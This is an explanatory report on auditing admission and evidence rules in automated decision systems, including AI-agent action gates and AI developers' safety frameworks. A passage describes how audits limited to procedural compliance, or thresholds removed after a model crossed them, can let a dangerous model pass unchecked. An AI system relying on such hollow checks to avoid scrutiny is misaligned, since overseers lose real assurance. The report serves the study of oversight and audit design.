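# Independent audit of gatekeeping rules in automated decision systems

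## What gatekeeping rules are and what an audit of them examines

An automated decision system is software that makes or largely determines decisions about people or actions, whether or not a human signs them off. Public agencies use them to sort benefit claims, lenders to score borrowers, and employers to filter job applications. Companies have also begun to place them between an AI agent (software that carries out tasks on its own) and the actions it proposes to take. The technology can be simple. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers everything from fixed rules to generative AI, at any point in the process, even where an officer makes the final decision.

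Gatekeeping rules determine which cases an automated decision system will consider, and what evidence it will consider, before it decides anything. An organisation that uses these rules needs to know whether they are good enough, but it may not be well placed to find out, because the rules also affect what its own staff get to look at. This is a reason to ask what an outside reviewer could find.

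### The stages of a decision

Gatekeeping rules include evidence rules and admission rules. An evidence rule determines which records, documents or signals the system considers. An admission rule determines which cases go forward to a decision and which the system closes, rejects or diverts beforehand. A decision rule then uses the admitted evidence to decide the outcome of each admitted case, such as a payment, a refusal or permission to act, and the person affected may be able to appeal. Some systems apply the admission rule first and turn cases away before collecting any evidence.

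A German credit dispute shows the stages in one person's case. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, a lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that scores consumers' creditworthiness. German law supplied part of the evidence rule by limiting which unpaid debts may count towards such a score. For example, a debt may count if a final judgment has established it or the debtor has expressly acknowledged it. It may also count if the debtor has received at least two formal notices, the first at least four weeks earlier, has been warned that a credit agency might take the debt into account, and has not contested it.

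SCHUFA turned the data into a score. According to the German court that referred the case, such a score normally determines whether and how a lender will contract with a person, so in practice the score works as an admission rule. A lender refused OQ, and she then asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she went to court.

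The referring court saw a gap here, since SCHUFA maintained that its customers made the actual decisions, while the lender lacked the information to explain the score. The CJEU closed the gap by treating the production of the score as itself an automated decision wherever a lender draws strongly on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the judges accepted the referring court's account of how heavily lenders rely on the scores, which means that a step that looks preliminary can decide the outcome.

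### Examples from benefits, lending, hiring and AI agents

In benefits work, the Canadian guide lists software that summarises a client's information for the officer who determines eligibility. The choice of what goes into that summary is an evidence rule, since an officer who works from the summary will not weigh what it omits. The guide also lists an automatic check that all mandatory fields are filled in before a form moves to the next step. The Government of Canada applies its directive to the summary but not to the completeness check, which it treats as a clerical task that does not replace anyone's judgment. This exclusion is a reasonable way to limit paperwork, but the check is still an admission rule because an empty field can stop a claim just as a low score can.

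Fannie Mae, the American company that buys home loans from lenders, used to have an admission rule in Desktop Underwriter, its automated system for assessing loan applications. The rule required a minimum credit score of 620 for a single borrower, or an average median score of 620 for several borrowers together, according to Orrick's *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score* (2025). Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025) removed this minimum for loan files created from 16 November 2025, and the system now relies on a broader analysis of risk factors. A borrower with a score of 610, whom the old rule would have stopped, now reaches the decision rule, where she may still be refused.

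Employers apply an admission rule when they use a résumé-screening tool to choose who gets an interview. Some have also adopted a questionable evidence rule. *Public Scrutiny of Automated Decisions*, by Rieke, Bogen and Robinson, describes employers who began using credit scores to evaluate job applicants, although most such scores are designed to predict events like a missed loan payment. Knowing this gave advocates a strong argument against the practice. Applicants themselves are badly placed to object because they know what they sent and that they were turned down, but can't see any score in between.

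*VeriWeave Govern* (2026) describes a system that checks evidence before it lets a company's AI agent act. The system gives each item of evidence a trust score based on features such as its authority, whether it is current and whether it is signed. An item counts only if its score reaches a set threshold and it is of the type the relevant policy requires, so no number of documents of the wrong type can replace one of the right type. In one example, the system allowed an action, sent it for review when the minimal supporting evidence was missing, and denied it when it would have sent secret data outside the company. The designers fitted the trust score on synthetic data, so it is unclear how well it would sort a real company's documents.

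An admission rule for agents can be simple. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a check intended to stop a coding agent from changing a program until the fault had been reproduced.

### Why the order matters

A decision rule applies only to the cases and evidence that the gatekeeping rules let through. If *x* is everything that is true of a case, *E(x)* is the file that remains after the evidence rule is applied, and *D* is the decision rule, then the outcome is *D(E(x))*. If a valid claim and an invalid claim leave identical files, *D* must treat them alike and gets one of them wrong, and no improvement to *D* will help. A rule that decides at random can treat them differently, but it still can't tell which claim is valid. If an admission rule closes the case first, *D* never runs, so its accuracy doesn't affect the outcome.

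A decision rule can trigger a request for more evidence, as the review option in *VeriWeave Govern* allows, but only for a case that has reached it. A closed case can be reopened if the person appeals and the appeal succeeds.

Gatekeeping rules can also combine into something that nobody wrote down. Tang, Carson and colleagues (2026), in *DealsFlow*, describe a system in use at a British fund that invests in young companies. A language model reads a company's pitch and rates it from 0 to 100 in six categories. Four of them are factual: market, finances, customer traction and difference from competitors. Under the evidence rule, a factual rating that no web source or company register supports cannot count for more than 78 if the company is at an early stage, 70 if its stage is unknown, and 60 if it is at a growth stage. The four factual categories carry 6.0 of the 9.0 units of weight, the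 founders 2.0 and the company's vision 1.0. A growth-stage company with no outside support for any factual category can therefore score at most

(1.0 × 100 + 2.0 × 100 + 6.0 × 60) / 9.0 = 73.3.

The system may also automatically reject applications that score below a threshold the fund sets, although it cannot approve any. If the fund set the threshold at 75 (an invented figure), every growth-stage company without outside support would be rejected, however good it was, and the people who make the final decision would not consider it. Neither rule contains this ban on its own, so a reviewer who read the two rules separately could easily miss it.

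### An invented benefits agency

This report will return to the following invented example. A benefits agency receives 100,000 claims. Software compares each claimant's documents with official records, and an admission rule closes the 20,000 claims whose documents match those records poorly. Officials examine the other 80,000 and find that 76,000 (95%) are valid. Nobody examines the 20,000 closed claims, so the agency doesn't know how many of them were valid.

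### Who can review a gatekeeping rule

The team that wrote a rule is the obvious first choice to audit it, because it has the data and knows why the threshold was set where it is. Such a team can also be frank about the rule's weaknesses. Boyd Carson and Vasiliki Carson, who wrote the DealsFlow paper with two others, work at the fund that uses the system. Tang and colleagues tested the system on 142 of the fund's own investments that were at least three years old, and reported that the cap on unsupported ratings added little by itself. Across the portfolio, investments that later exceeded twice their cost had outside support for 64% of their factual categories, against 38% for those the fund wrote off. The paper warns that this support may partly reflect hindsight, because successful companies leave more traces and the searches were not limited to what was public when the fund invested.

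Some teams will not publish results that count against their own designs. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, recognises the value of self-assessment but concludes that it is unlikely to be enough, partly because organisations may be more forgiving of themselves than outsiders would be.

Auditors from another team in the same organisation have some independence. They typically check source code, training data and model quality, and assess compliance with outside regulations. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) point out in *Can AI be Auditable?* that internal auditors' findings rarely reach anyone outside the organisation, which is one reason the public gives internal audits little credit. In the benefits agency, an internal audit team could sample the closed claims immediately, but management would decide whether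 to tell claimants the result.

An outside firm does not share the agency's reporting lines, but it depends on the agency for access, and its competence may be hard to judge. In the DRCF's 2022 discussion paper *Auditing algorithms*, four British regulators found that auditors could enter the market without any assurance of their quality, except in highly regulated sectors such as health and aviation. They also found few specific rules or standards to audit against. They concluded that an audit without commonly agreed standards can provide advice but not assurance.

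Regulators and courts can compel answers. Britain's competition authority can demand data and code from businesses and require individuals to attend interviews, and the country's financial regulator can commission a report from a "skilled person". According to the DRCF, regulators examine both the algorithm and the whole process around it, including human oversight. That wider scope suits gatekeeping rules, which are often outside the model that makes the prediction.

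English judges who review public decisions generally ask whether the process was lawful, not whether the outcome was right. A lawful process includes a duty to consider all relevant information and nothing irrelevant. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) applies that duty to automated systems. The duty is very nearly a legal test for evidence rules, and a reviewer can apply it by examining the choice of factors, the training data and the inputs, without understanding how the model works internally.

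In an independent audit, a party that neither wrote nor runs the rules examines them against a stated standard and can publish an adverse finding. The agency's own staff cannot meet that definition, but an outside firm might, depending on how much independence its contract gives it.

### How an audit differs from an appeal, an impact assessment and published code

An audit can examine conformance (whether the system follows its written rule) and adequacy (whether the rule is good enough for its purpose, judged by a standard outside the rule). NTIA includes both in its list of audit questions, which covers whether the system performs as claimed, whether it is fit for purpose where people use it, and how relevant and broad the data are.

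For a gate that requires human approval, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends observing whether the reviewer receives the necessary evidence, whether a rejection blocks every path to the action, and whether a modified action needs fresh approval. The author's own approval queue, built to reserve certain decisions for humans, failed this audit.

Canada's federal rules on automated decisions include audit alongside other safeguards. The government amended the rules on 24 June 2025, partly to strengthen testing and monitoring, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The earlier text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already set separate duties for impact assessment, release of source code, expert review and recourse for clients. For proprietary software, it also reserved the government's right to authorise audits by outside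 parties.

Recourse, or appeal, deals with one case. If a claimant shows that the benefits agency wrongly closed her claim, the agency reopens it, but the admission rule may go on closing claims like hers. An audit examines the rule, so it also covers people who never appealed. It can also take far less work than reviewing every case. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate kidneys from deceased donors, proposes that clinicians review 113 rules instead of 21,574 individual organs. They would keep each rule provisionally, refer the organs it covers back to human decision-makers one at a time, or flag it for the opposite action because policy or research had changed. The evidence for this approach is thin so far, because an AI agent rather than a panel of clinicians carried out the exploratory audit, and the agent selected the literature and developed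 the criteria itself.

An impact assessment is a forecast of a system's effects. Canadian departments must complete one before they put a system into production, using the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a scored questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The official in charge of the programme is also responsible for completing the assessment. The result is useful, particularly for risks that no test can reproduce in advance, but it remains the organisation's own forecast. In the benefits agency, officials might have written before launch that the matching rule could turn away some valid claims, but they would have to examine closed claims to find out how many it had turned away.

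Publishing a system's code makes it more transparent but doesn't examine it. Verma and colleagues distinguish transparency, which concerns the information available about a system, from auditability, which is the capacity for someone independent to evaluate it against set standards, even if its workings are hard to follow. Code can help with such an evaluation, and some of it is easy to read, such as a line that checks whether a person is at least 21. But the code of a predictive model expresses statistical relationships that may involve thousands of features, and Rieke and colleagues argue that a system's purpose and policies often matter more than its technical details. If the benefits agency published its matching software, anyone could look up how poor a match had to be before the agency closed a claim, but they would still have to review the closed claims to learn which were valid.

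## Following a rule and having an adequate rule

An agency can apply its admission rule exactly as written and still turn away people it should have paid. A reviewer therefore has to test separately whether the agency followed the rule and whether the rule is adequate.

A system conforms to its written rule if it produces the result the rule gives in every case the rule covers. A reviewer can check this by comparing the rule with a log of the system's actions, without judging whether the rule is a good one.

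A rule is adequate if its results meet an outside standard, such as a statute or a limit on wrongful rejections (cases the rule turned away that should have gone forward). A rule judged by its own terms would always pass, which is the source of the circularity in self-certification. A rule can meet one standard and fail another, so calling a rule adequate means little without naming the standard.

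Suppose the written rule requires the benefits agency's software to treat a surname that differs from the official record as a poor match and close the claim. The software compares surnames without error, so it always follows the rule. But it closes the valid claim of a widow who has gone back to her maiden name, because the record still has her married name. If this happens often, the rule is inadequate by any standard that limits wrongful rejections.

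Now suppose the agency rewrites the rule so that an official examines every claim with a mismatched surname, and a trial shows that this works well. A programmer forgets to remove the old instruction, and the software keeps closing those claims. The rule is adequate, but the system does not conform to it. The widow is no better off, but the agency needs to know whether the fault is in the rule or the software, because correcting the software will not repair a bad rule. Financial auditors make a similar distinction when they test a control's design separately from its operation.

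### Four standards for judging a rule

A reviewer can judge a gatekeeping rule by whether it is lawful and accurate, spreads its errors fairly, and serves its stated purpose. Evidence can settle part of each of these four questions, but the rest requires judgement.

| Standard | What evidence can settle | What needs a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | What the rule does, and to whom | What the law permits where its wording is open |
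| Accuracy | How often the rule stops valid cases or lets invalid ones through | How many errors of each kind are tolerable |
| Fair spread of errors | The error rates for each group | Which groups to compare, and which rates should be equal |
| Fitness for purpose | Whether using the rule brings about the stated aim | Whether the aim is a good one, and what costs it justifies |

A gatekeeping rule can be unlawful even when the system applying it is accurate. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) points out, for example, that the EU AI Act prohibits systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer that used staff's facial expressions to help decide promotions would break this prohibition even if the system read every face correctly.

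Judging a rule's accuracy involves choosing which errors matter more. If the benefits agency's admission rule lets an invalid claim through, an official still examines it and can refuse it, so the mistake takes up some working time. If the agency closes a valid claim, nobody looks at it again unless the claimant appeals. Most people would accept many errors of the first kind to avoid one of the second, but measurement alone can't determine how many.

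Fairness involves a harder choice because reasonable-sounding measures of it can conflict. Suppose a rule closes 10% of valid claims and 80% of invalid claims in each of two groups of 1,000 claimants. In group A, 900 claims are valid, so the rule closes 90 valid claims and 80 invalid ones. In group B, 600 are valid, so it closes 60 valid claims and 320 invalid ones. A person with a valid claim has the same chance of having it closed in either group, but 53% of closures in group A are mistakes, against 16% in group B. To make those percentages equal, the agency would have to close valid or invalid claims at different rates in the two groups, unless the rule closed no valid claims. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for risk scores in 2017, and Mukundan and colleagues conclude from it that success on one measure is not enough to certify a system as fair.

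Whether a rule is fit for purpose depends on the effect of using it. A model may correctly predict which employees will leave within a year, but this doesn't show that rejecting applicants with low scores will give an employer a better workforce.

### The CANONIC benchmark

CANONIC is a set of rules, enforced by software, that determines which documents may enter a managed collection of text. Dexter Hadley, a physician who founded the foundation that runs it, developed it because language models produce text faster than anyone can check it. In the preprint *CANONIC*, Hadley (2026) compares the framework to a compiler, which rejects badly formed code without judging whether the program gives the right answer. The paper deals with text rather than claims or applications from people, but it is useful here because it measures conformance and adequacy separately.

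Every claim in a document must pass three gates, and Hadley explains how an author could pass each of them without supplying anything of substance:

- The vocabulary gate rejects a claim that uses a term the collection has not defined. An author can satisfy it with a circular definition, such as "X: guidance pertaining to X".
- The evidence gate requires the claim to cite an entry in a ledger, a record that authors can add to but not alter. An author can write an invented finding into the ledger and then cite it.
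- The scope gate requires the evidence to fall within a period that the document declares. The author declares the period, and can choose the dates that suit the claim.

The gates check only that something is present. The automatic completeness check in the Canadian guide has the same weakness, since a claimant can type anything into a mandatory field.

Hadley's collection passed its validation, which showed conformance. But he had written the content with the help of AI models, written the validators and supplied the evidence, and he acknowledges that "producer, validator, and evidence are the same party".

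He therefore ran a separate benchmark to find out whether the gates keep unreliable text out. He fixed the plan before any test and rebuilt the gates from their published rules. Three language models, from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, labelled texts as sound or unsound by reading the prose alone. Hadley then measured how closely each gate's decisions followed the labels, using a correlation called φ. If *a* and *b* are the numbers of sound and unsound texts that a gate admits, and *c* and *d* are the numbers of sound and unsound texts that it rejects, then

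φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

A perfect gate scores 1, and a gate whose decisions are unrelated to the labels scores 0. On a balanced set of 480 texts, CANONIC's gates scored −0.01. A gate would get this score if, for example, it admitted 119 of 240 sound texts and 121 of 240 unsound ones.

Hadley tested three alternatives alongside the structural gates. One measured how similar a text was to the existing collection, another searched the collection for passages supporting the claim, and the last used a language model to judge the text. The figures are values of φ except in the second row, where every text was unsound.

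| Texts | Structural gates | Similarity | Supporting passages | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 synthetic texts | −0.01 | 0.02 | – | 0.87 |
| 62 synthetic texts written to defeat the checks | admitted 98% | – | – | caught 48% |
| 124 texts on CANONIC's own specialist subject | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| 47 real texts, including retracted papers and content-farm articles | 0.00 | −0.20 | – | 0.27 |

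The language-model judge did well on general subjects but could not tell real from invented material on an unfamiliar specialist subject. Its catch rate also fell from 88% to 48% when another model wrote texts to get past it. The search for supporting passages did better on the specialist subject, but it rejected 72% of true claims when Hadley removed each claim from the collection before testing it. When he left the claims in, it scored a perfect 1.0 because it counted each claim as support for itself.

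The score of −0.01 may reflect how the test set was built. Hadley describes the 480 texts as a balanced two-by-two set. If this means that he included equal numbers of sound and unsound texts both with and without proper citations, a gate that checks only for citations would score about zero by design. The result would then confirm that the gate cannot detect falsehood, but it would not measure how often properly cited text is false in practice.

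The labels are also open to question. The three models agreed closely with one another, but when they read abstracts of papers retracted for fraud, they marked none as unsound. The fraud was in the data and did not show in the prose. One of the three was a Claude model, from the family Hadley had used to build the framework, so the panel was not fully independent of it. Hadley nevertheless published a result that counts against his own gates, and he concludes that they make text accountable but cannot establish that it is true.

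### Checks that depend on a complete list

*Beyond Policy Engines* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines a related weakness in systems that authorise actions. A policy engine is software that compares a proposed action with a set of policies and allows or denies it. Suppose two policies must approve an action. Policy A permits it and policy B forbids it, but the software that collects the policies gives the engine only A. The engine applies A correctly and allows an action that should not go ahead.

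The authors, from a security company in Chengdu, propose a further check. It uses an independently accepted list of authorities, which they call a constitution, to work out which policies are required, and refuses the action if one is missing. This would catch the missing policy B. But if the constitution names only A, and a rightful authority outside it requires B, the check would miss B because it has nothing to compare the constitution with. The check therefore assumes that the constitution includes every rightful authority whose policy is required. The authors call this assumption "constitutional adequacy" and state that their work does not establish it.

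An auditor of the benefits agency could face the same limit. She might confirm that the software applies every evidence rule in the agency's manual and still miss that a statute requires the agency to consider a document the manual leaves out. She would have to read the statute to find the omission.

The experiments mostly concern conformance. Wang and colleagues ran 72 scenarios through two policy engines, producing 144 records. Of the 111 records that matched the expected result, only six were admissions, and the rest were expected refusals or cases the gate left undecided. A later review found that the gate still admitted a payment request after the reviewer deleted a field that the written contract required. The program used to check the gate made the same mistake, so comparing the two had not revealed it. The authors disclose that the reviews were separate from the development work but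 not institutionally independent, and that AI tools carried out parts of the reviews under the authors' direction.

In *UGAF-ITS*, Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026) combined 154 obligations from three AI governance instruments into 12 controls for transport systems, and their software linked each obligation to a document that should serve as evidence. They similarly claim to have established only the catalogue's structure, and say that no outside assessment has yet tested whether organisations using it would be ready to comply.

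### Auditing compliance with a policy and auditing the policy

AI developers' safety frameworks show how the distinction affects what a company asks its auditors to do. These frameworks are company policies on catastrophic risk, not automated decision systems, but their thresholds work like admission rules for new models. The company promises to add safeguards or pause before going further if a model's dangerous capabilities reach a threshold.

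Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The Emirati company G42 promised independent internal audits to verify compliance with its policy, but the assessors gave this only 25% because the audits would not examine whether the controls worked. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which was replaced in February 2026, committed the company to a third-party review about once a year, but limited the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A company could pass such a review every year even if its threshold was too high to stop a dangerous model.

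A company can also make compliance easier by weakening the policy. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The next month, xAI published the final framework without those thresholds. An auditor checking Grok 4 against the final framework could therefore not report that it had crossed them, but one assessing the framework itself could ask why xAI had removed them.

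Most of the frameworks would give that second auditor little to assess. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words like "severe" or "meaningful" without saying what would count.

The assessors acknowledge that they scored whether a framework contains a commitment, and did not test whether the company keeps it or whether it is strong enough. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. The assessors also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

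### The validity case

Mukundan and colleagues propose that an institution write a "validity case" before it relies on a system's output. This would give a reviewer something definite to examine when judging whether a rule is adequate. The document would identify each claim about people that the decision depends on, with the evidence for it. It would also state the limits of the system's use, who responds to challenges, and what changes would require a new assessment.

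Their main example is an employer that wants to reject applicants automatically if a model predicts they will leave within a year. The model has performed well on past employees, and managers describe a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The employer is relying on a forecast, a judgement of character, and a belief that rejecting these applicants will improve recruitment. A reviewer would check the evidence for these claims in several ways:

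- Construct validity is whether the score measures what people say it measures. Employees also leave because of working conditions or better offers, so a forecast of departure does not measure diligence.
- Internal validity is whether the evidence supports the relationship claimed. A prestigious education may predict good ratings because both reflect earlier advantages.
- External validity is whether the evidence applies to the people now affected. The employer tested the model on people it had hired, who may differ from the applicants it would reject.

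More data of the same kind would not justify the claim about diligence. Let *o* be everything in the employer's records and *z* an applicant's diligence, which the records don't show. A model of both has the form *p(o) q(z | o)*, where *p(o)* describes the records and *q(z | o)* describes how diligence relates to them. Two models can have the same *p(o)* but differ widely in *q*. More records improve the estimate of *p(o)* but cannot establish which *q* is right, so the employer needs another source of evidence or a justified assumption.

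If the reviewer finds that a claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it. If there is too little evidence, the institution must obtain more, narrow the use or wait. If the evidence supports a limited use, the institution may rely on the claim only for that use. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution must suspend its reliance on it and reconsider past decisions. In the hiring example, the employer would have to withdraw the claim about diligence, including from its guidance to managers. It could not reject anyone automatically until it had evidence about applicants in general and about the effects of the policy.

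The proposal is promising because a reviewer can judge each claim separately instead of giving the whole system a single verdict. But nobody has yet shown that it improves decisions, and according to the proposal, a completed template provides no assurance. An institution could put empty text under every heading, much as an author can satisfy CANONIC's gates with empty text. The reviewer still needs subject knowledge, access to the evidence and enough independence to say when a completed template falls short.

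### Is adequacy too vague to audit?

One objection is that adequacy depends on values, so two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same rule. A reader can still use both conclusions if they know the standard behind each. For example, Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, another project that rates AI companies, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues scored only the commitments in each company's framework, whereas AI Lab Watch also considered broader safety practices.

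Stating the standard removes much of the vagueness, preferably before testing starts, as Mukundan and colleagues recommend. An auditor can test whether a rule closes "no more than 2% of valid claims, overall and in each region", but it is hard to audit whether a rule is "fair to claimants". Choosing 2% is a value judgement that the legislature or the agency should make openly, while measuring the result against it is ordinary empirical work. If an organisation won't state a standard, the auditor can report that as a finding.

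Some rules also fail by any reasonable standard. If a rule closed half of all valid claims, the auditor would not need to decide whether the limit for such closures should be 2% or 5%, because the rule would fail either way.

The objection is right that someone has to choose the standard, and an organisation that chooses its own may pick one it can easily meet. Mukundan and colleagues accept that no single level of accuracy suits every system. They would have the assessor justify the required evidence in terms of how serious the errors are, who suffers them, whether anyone can reverse them and what alternatives exist. Where people still disagree, as they might over the two measures of fairness above, the auditor can report both results and leave the choice to the people accountable for it.

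The benefits agency would find it easier to set a standard than to check whether its rule meets it. It could adopt the 2% limit tomorrow and still not know whether the rule met that limit, because nobody has examined the 20,000 closed claims.

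## Why rejected cases hide a rule's errors

An admission rule can let a bad case in or keep a good case out, but an organisation normally sees only the first kind of error. When the benefits agency closes a valid claim, nobody records a mistake, because closing the claim prevented anyone from examining it. Statisticians say such data have selective labels, because they contain the true outcome of a case, its label, only if an earlier decision let the case through.

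### How bail decisions hide their errors

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) explains the problem using bail. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. If the judge releases him, the court later learns whether he came back for his hearing. If the judge detains him, he has no chance to miss it, so nobody learns whether he would have come back and detaining him was a mistake.

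An outcome can also be missing partly because a defendant is poor. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a judge may set bail that a defendant can't afford, so he stays in jail. No one then observes how he would have behaved if released.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studied arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court. Out of every 1,000 defendants, about 112 were released and failed to appear, 624 were released and appeared, and 264 stayed in jail. The court's records are consistent with any failure rate for the whole group from 11.2%, if all 264 would have appeared after being released, to 37.6%, if none of them would have.

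Lenders and employers have the same difficulty, since a lender learns whether someone repays only by making the loan, and an employer learns how someone works only by hiring them. The benefits agency, however, can check a closed claim without paying it, because the claim's validity depends on facts about the claimant that an official can examine. A court can't find out whether a detained defendant would have returned unless it releases him, so some of the remedies below are much more burdensome for a court than for the agency.

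### The missing term in the benefits example

Let *A* = 1 if the agency admits a claim and *A* = 0 if it closes it, and let *Y* = 1 if the claim is valid. The share of all claims that are valid is

P(Y=1) = P(Y=1 | A=1) P(A=1) + P(Y=1 | A=0) P(A=0).

The agency admits 80% of claims and closes 20%, and its officials found that 95% of the admitted claims were valid. This gives it three of the four quantities on the right. The fourth, P(Y=1 | A=0), is the share of closed claims that were valid, and the agency has no observations of it at all. If this unknown share is *q*, then

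P(Y=1) = 0.95 × 0.80 + *q* × 0.20 = 0.76 + 0.20*q*.

Since *q* can be anything from 0 to 1, the valid share of all claims can range from 76% to 96%, and the number of wrongful rejections, 20,000*q*, can range from 0 to 20,000.

| Valid claims among the 20,000 closed | Valid share of all claims | Share of valid claims that the rule closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.0% | 0% |
| 1,551 | 77.6% | 2.0% |
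| 10,000 | 86.0% | 11.6% |
| 19,000 | 95.0% | 20.0% |
| 20,000 | 96.0% | 20.8% |

If the agency limited wrongful rejections to 2% of valid claims, its rule would pass with 1,551 and fail with 1,552. With 19,000 wrongful rejections, closed claims would be valid exactly as often as admitted ones, so the rule would do no better than closing claims at random. But the agency's report would be the same in every row of the table, because it covers only the 80,000 examined claims.

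The agency would still learn nothing about *q* from ten times as many claims under the same rule. The gap between the lowest and highest possible valid share always equals the share of claims closed, so here it is 20 percentage points. A stricter rule closes more claims and therefore widens the gap.

A stricter rule can also make the published figures look better. Suppose the agency demands a closer match and closes another 10,000 claims, of which 9,000 are valid. Officials now examine 70,000 claims and find 67,000 valid, so the published valid share rises from 95% to 95.7%. A reader would probably take this as an improvement, although 9,000 more people have lost valid claims.

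The accuracy figures that regulators receive could have the same problem. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, but Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that figures based only on observed outcomes may overstate performance where it matters most. For instance, a bail system could look accurate even if many of the people it kept in jail would not have reoffended.

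### Why admitted cases are a poor guide to rejected ones

The agency could estimate *q* by training a model on the admitted claims and applying it to the closed ones, but the estimate may be poor. As De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, such a model estimates P(Y | X, A=1), where *X* stands for the recorded features of a case, while the agency wants P(Y | X). For the kinds of case that the rule always rejects, the model can only extrapolate.

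Admitted cases can stand in for rejected ones if two conditions hold. Among cases with the same recorded features, admission must be unrelated to the true outcome. Every combination of recorded features *x* must also have some chance of admission, meaning P(A=1 | X=x) > 0.

Human decision-makers often break the first condition. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan et al., 2022) notes that judges probably act on information that the data do not fully capture. Two defendants with identical records may differ in ways that were obvious in the courtroom. If the judge released one and detained the other because of those differences, the released defendant's behavior is weak evidence of how the detained defendant would have behaved.

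Fixed automated rules break the second condition instead. The agency's software uses only how well the documents match, so no private information affects its decisions. But it never admits a claim below the threshold, so officials never examine one. Replacing officials with software may therefore solve one statistical problem but create another that is arguably worse, because adjusting the existing records cannot fix it.

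### How retraining preserves the error

Organisations often retrain their models on recent data. If those data contain only admitted cases, retraining can leave an error in the admission rule in place or make it larger. The root cause, according to D'Amour (2025) in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, is that an organisation's evaluation data come from the decision system it hopes to improve.

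Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove how bad this can get with a small example, told here as a story about loans. Every applicant would repay. Nine in ten have the feature *x* = −1 and the rest have *x* = 1. The lender estimates the chance of repayment as

σ(θx) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θx)),

where θ is a number between 0 and some maximum *B*, and it lends whenever θx is at least zero.

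If the lender knew every applicant's outcome, its best choice would be θ = 0. Everyone would then have an estimated repayment chance of one half and get a loan. If the lender instead starts with θ slightly above zero, it lends only to applicants with *x* = 1, all of whom repay. When it retrains on these loans, the best fit is the largest θ available, because that brings the estimate for *x* = 1 closest to certainty. If *B* is 4, the retrained model gives the other applicants a 1.8% chance of repaying. The lender therefore rejects nine in ten applicants, all of whom would have repaid. Each new batch of data still appears to confirm the model because it includes only loans to applicants with *x* = 1.

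The example is artificial because the lender isn't allowed to use a negative θ, which would fit the full data better. It shows what can happen in the worst case, but we can't infer from it how often real lenders end up there. Valdrighi and colleagues also ran a more realistic simulation, based on American credit scores, in which the lender's decisions changed applicants' scores over 400 rounds of retraining. Retraining only on accepted applicants produced a model further from the one full information would have produced than their own method did, and adding data from earlier rounds made almost no difference. A standard statistical correction for missing outcomes did much worse and diverged, possibly because it requires every applicant to have some chance of a loan and the lender used a fixed threshold.

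The same circularity can arise inside an AI system. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate in which a low-compute model predicts how useful each possible task would be, and a high-compute model carries out only the promising ones. The results are then used to retrain the low-compute model. If that model underrates some type of task, the high-compute model never runs it, so there is no result to correct the rating.

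Efficiency figures would not reveal the problem either. Suppose the predictions cost nothing and the gate admits no useless tasks. If it now blocks a random half of the useful ones, total value and total cost both fall by half, so the value per unit of cost stays the same. Wang, Qu and colleagues therefore want developers to report the total value alongside the ratio. They also include a small audit sample of blocked tasks, and would measure how common useful tasks are in a pool drawn independently of the gate. This is a position paper, so the design still needs testing, but they evidently don't expect a gate's own results to show which useful tasks it misses.

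### Examining a known random share

The most reliable remedy is to let some cases past the rule at random. Suppose the agency randomly selects 2% of the claims it would otherwise close, and officials examine the 400 selected claims and find that 60 are valid. Each claim had a 1 in 50 chance of selection, so the agency can estimate that its rule closes 60 × 50 = 3,000 valid claims. That is 3.8% of all 79,000 valid claims, well above a 2% limit. The estimate's margin of error depends on the sample size.

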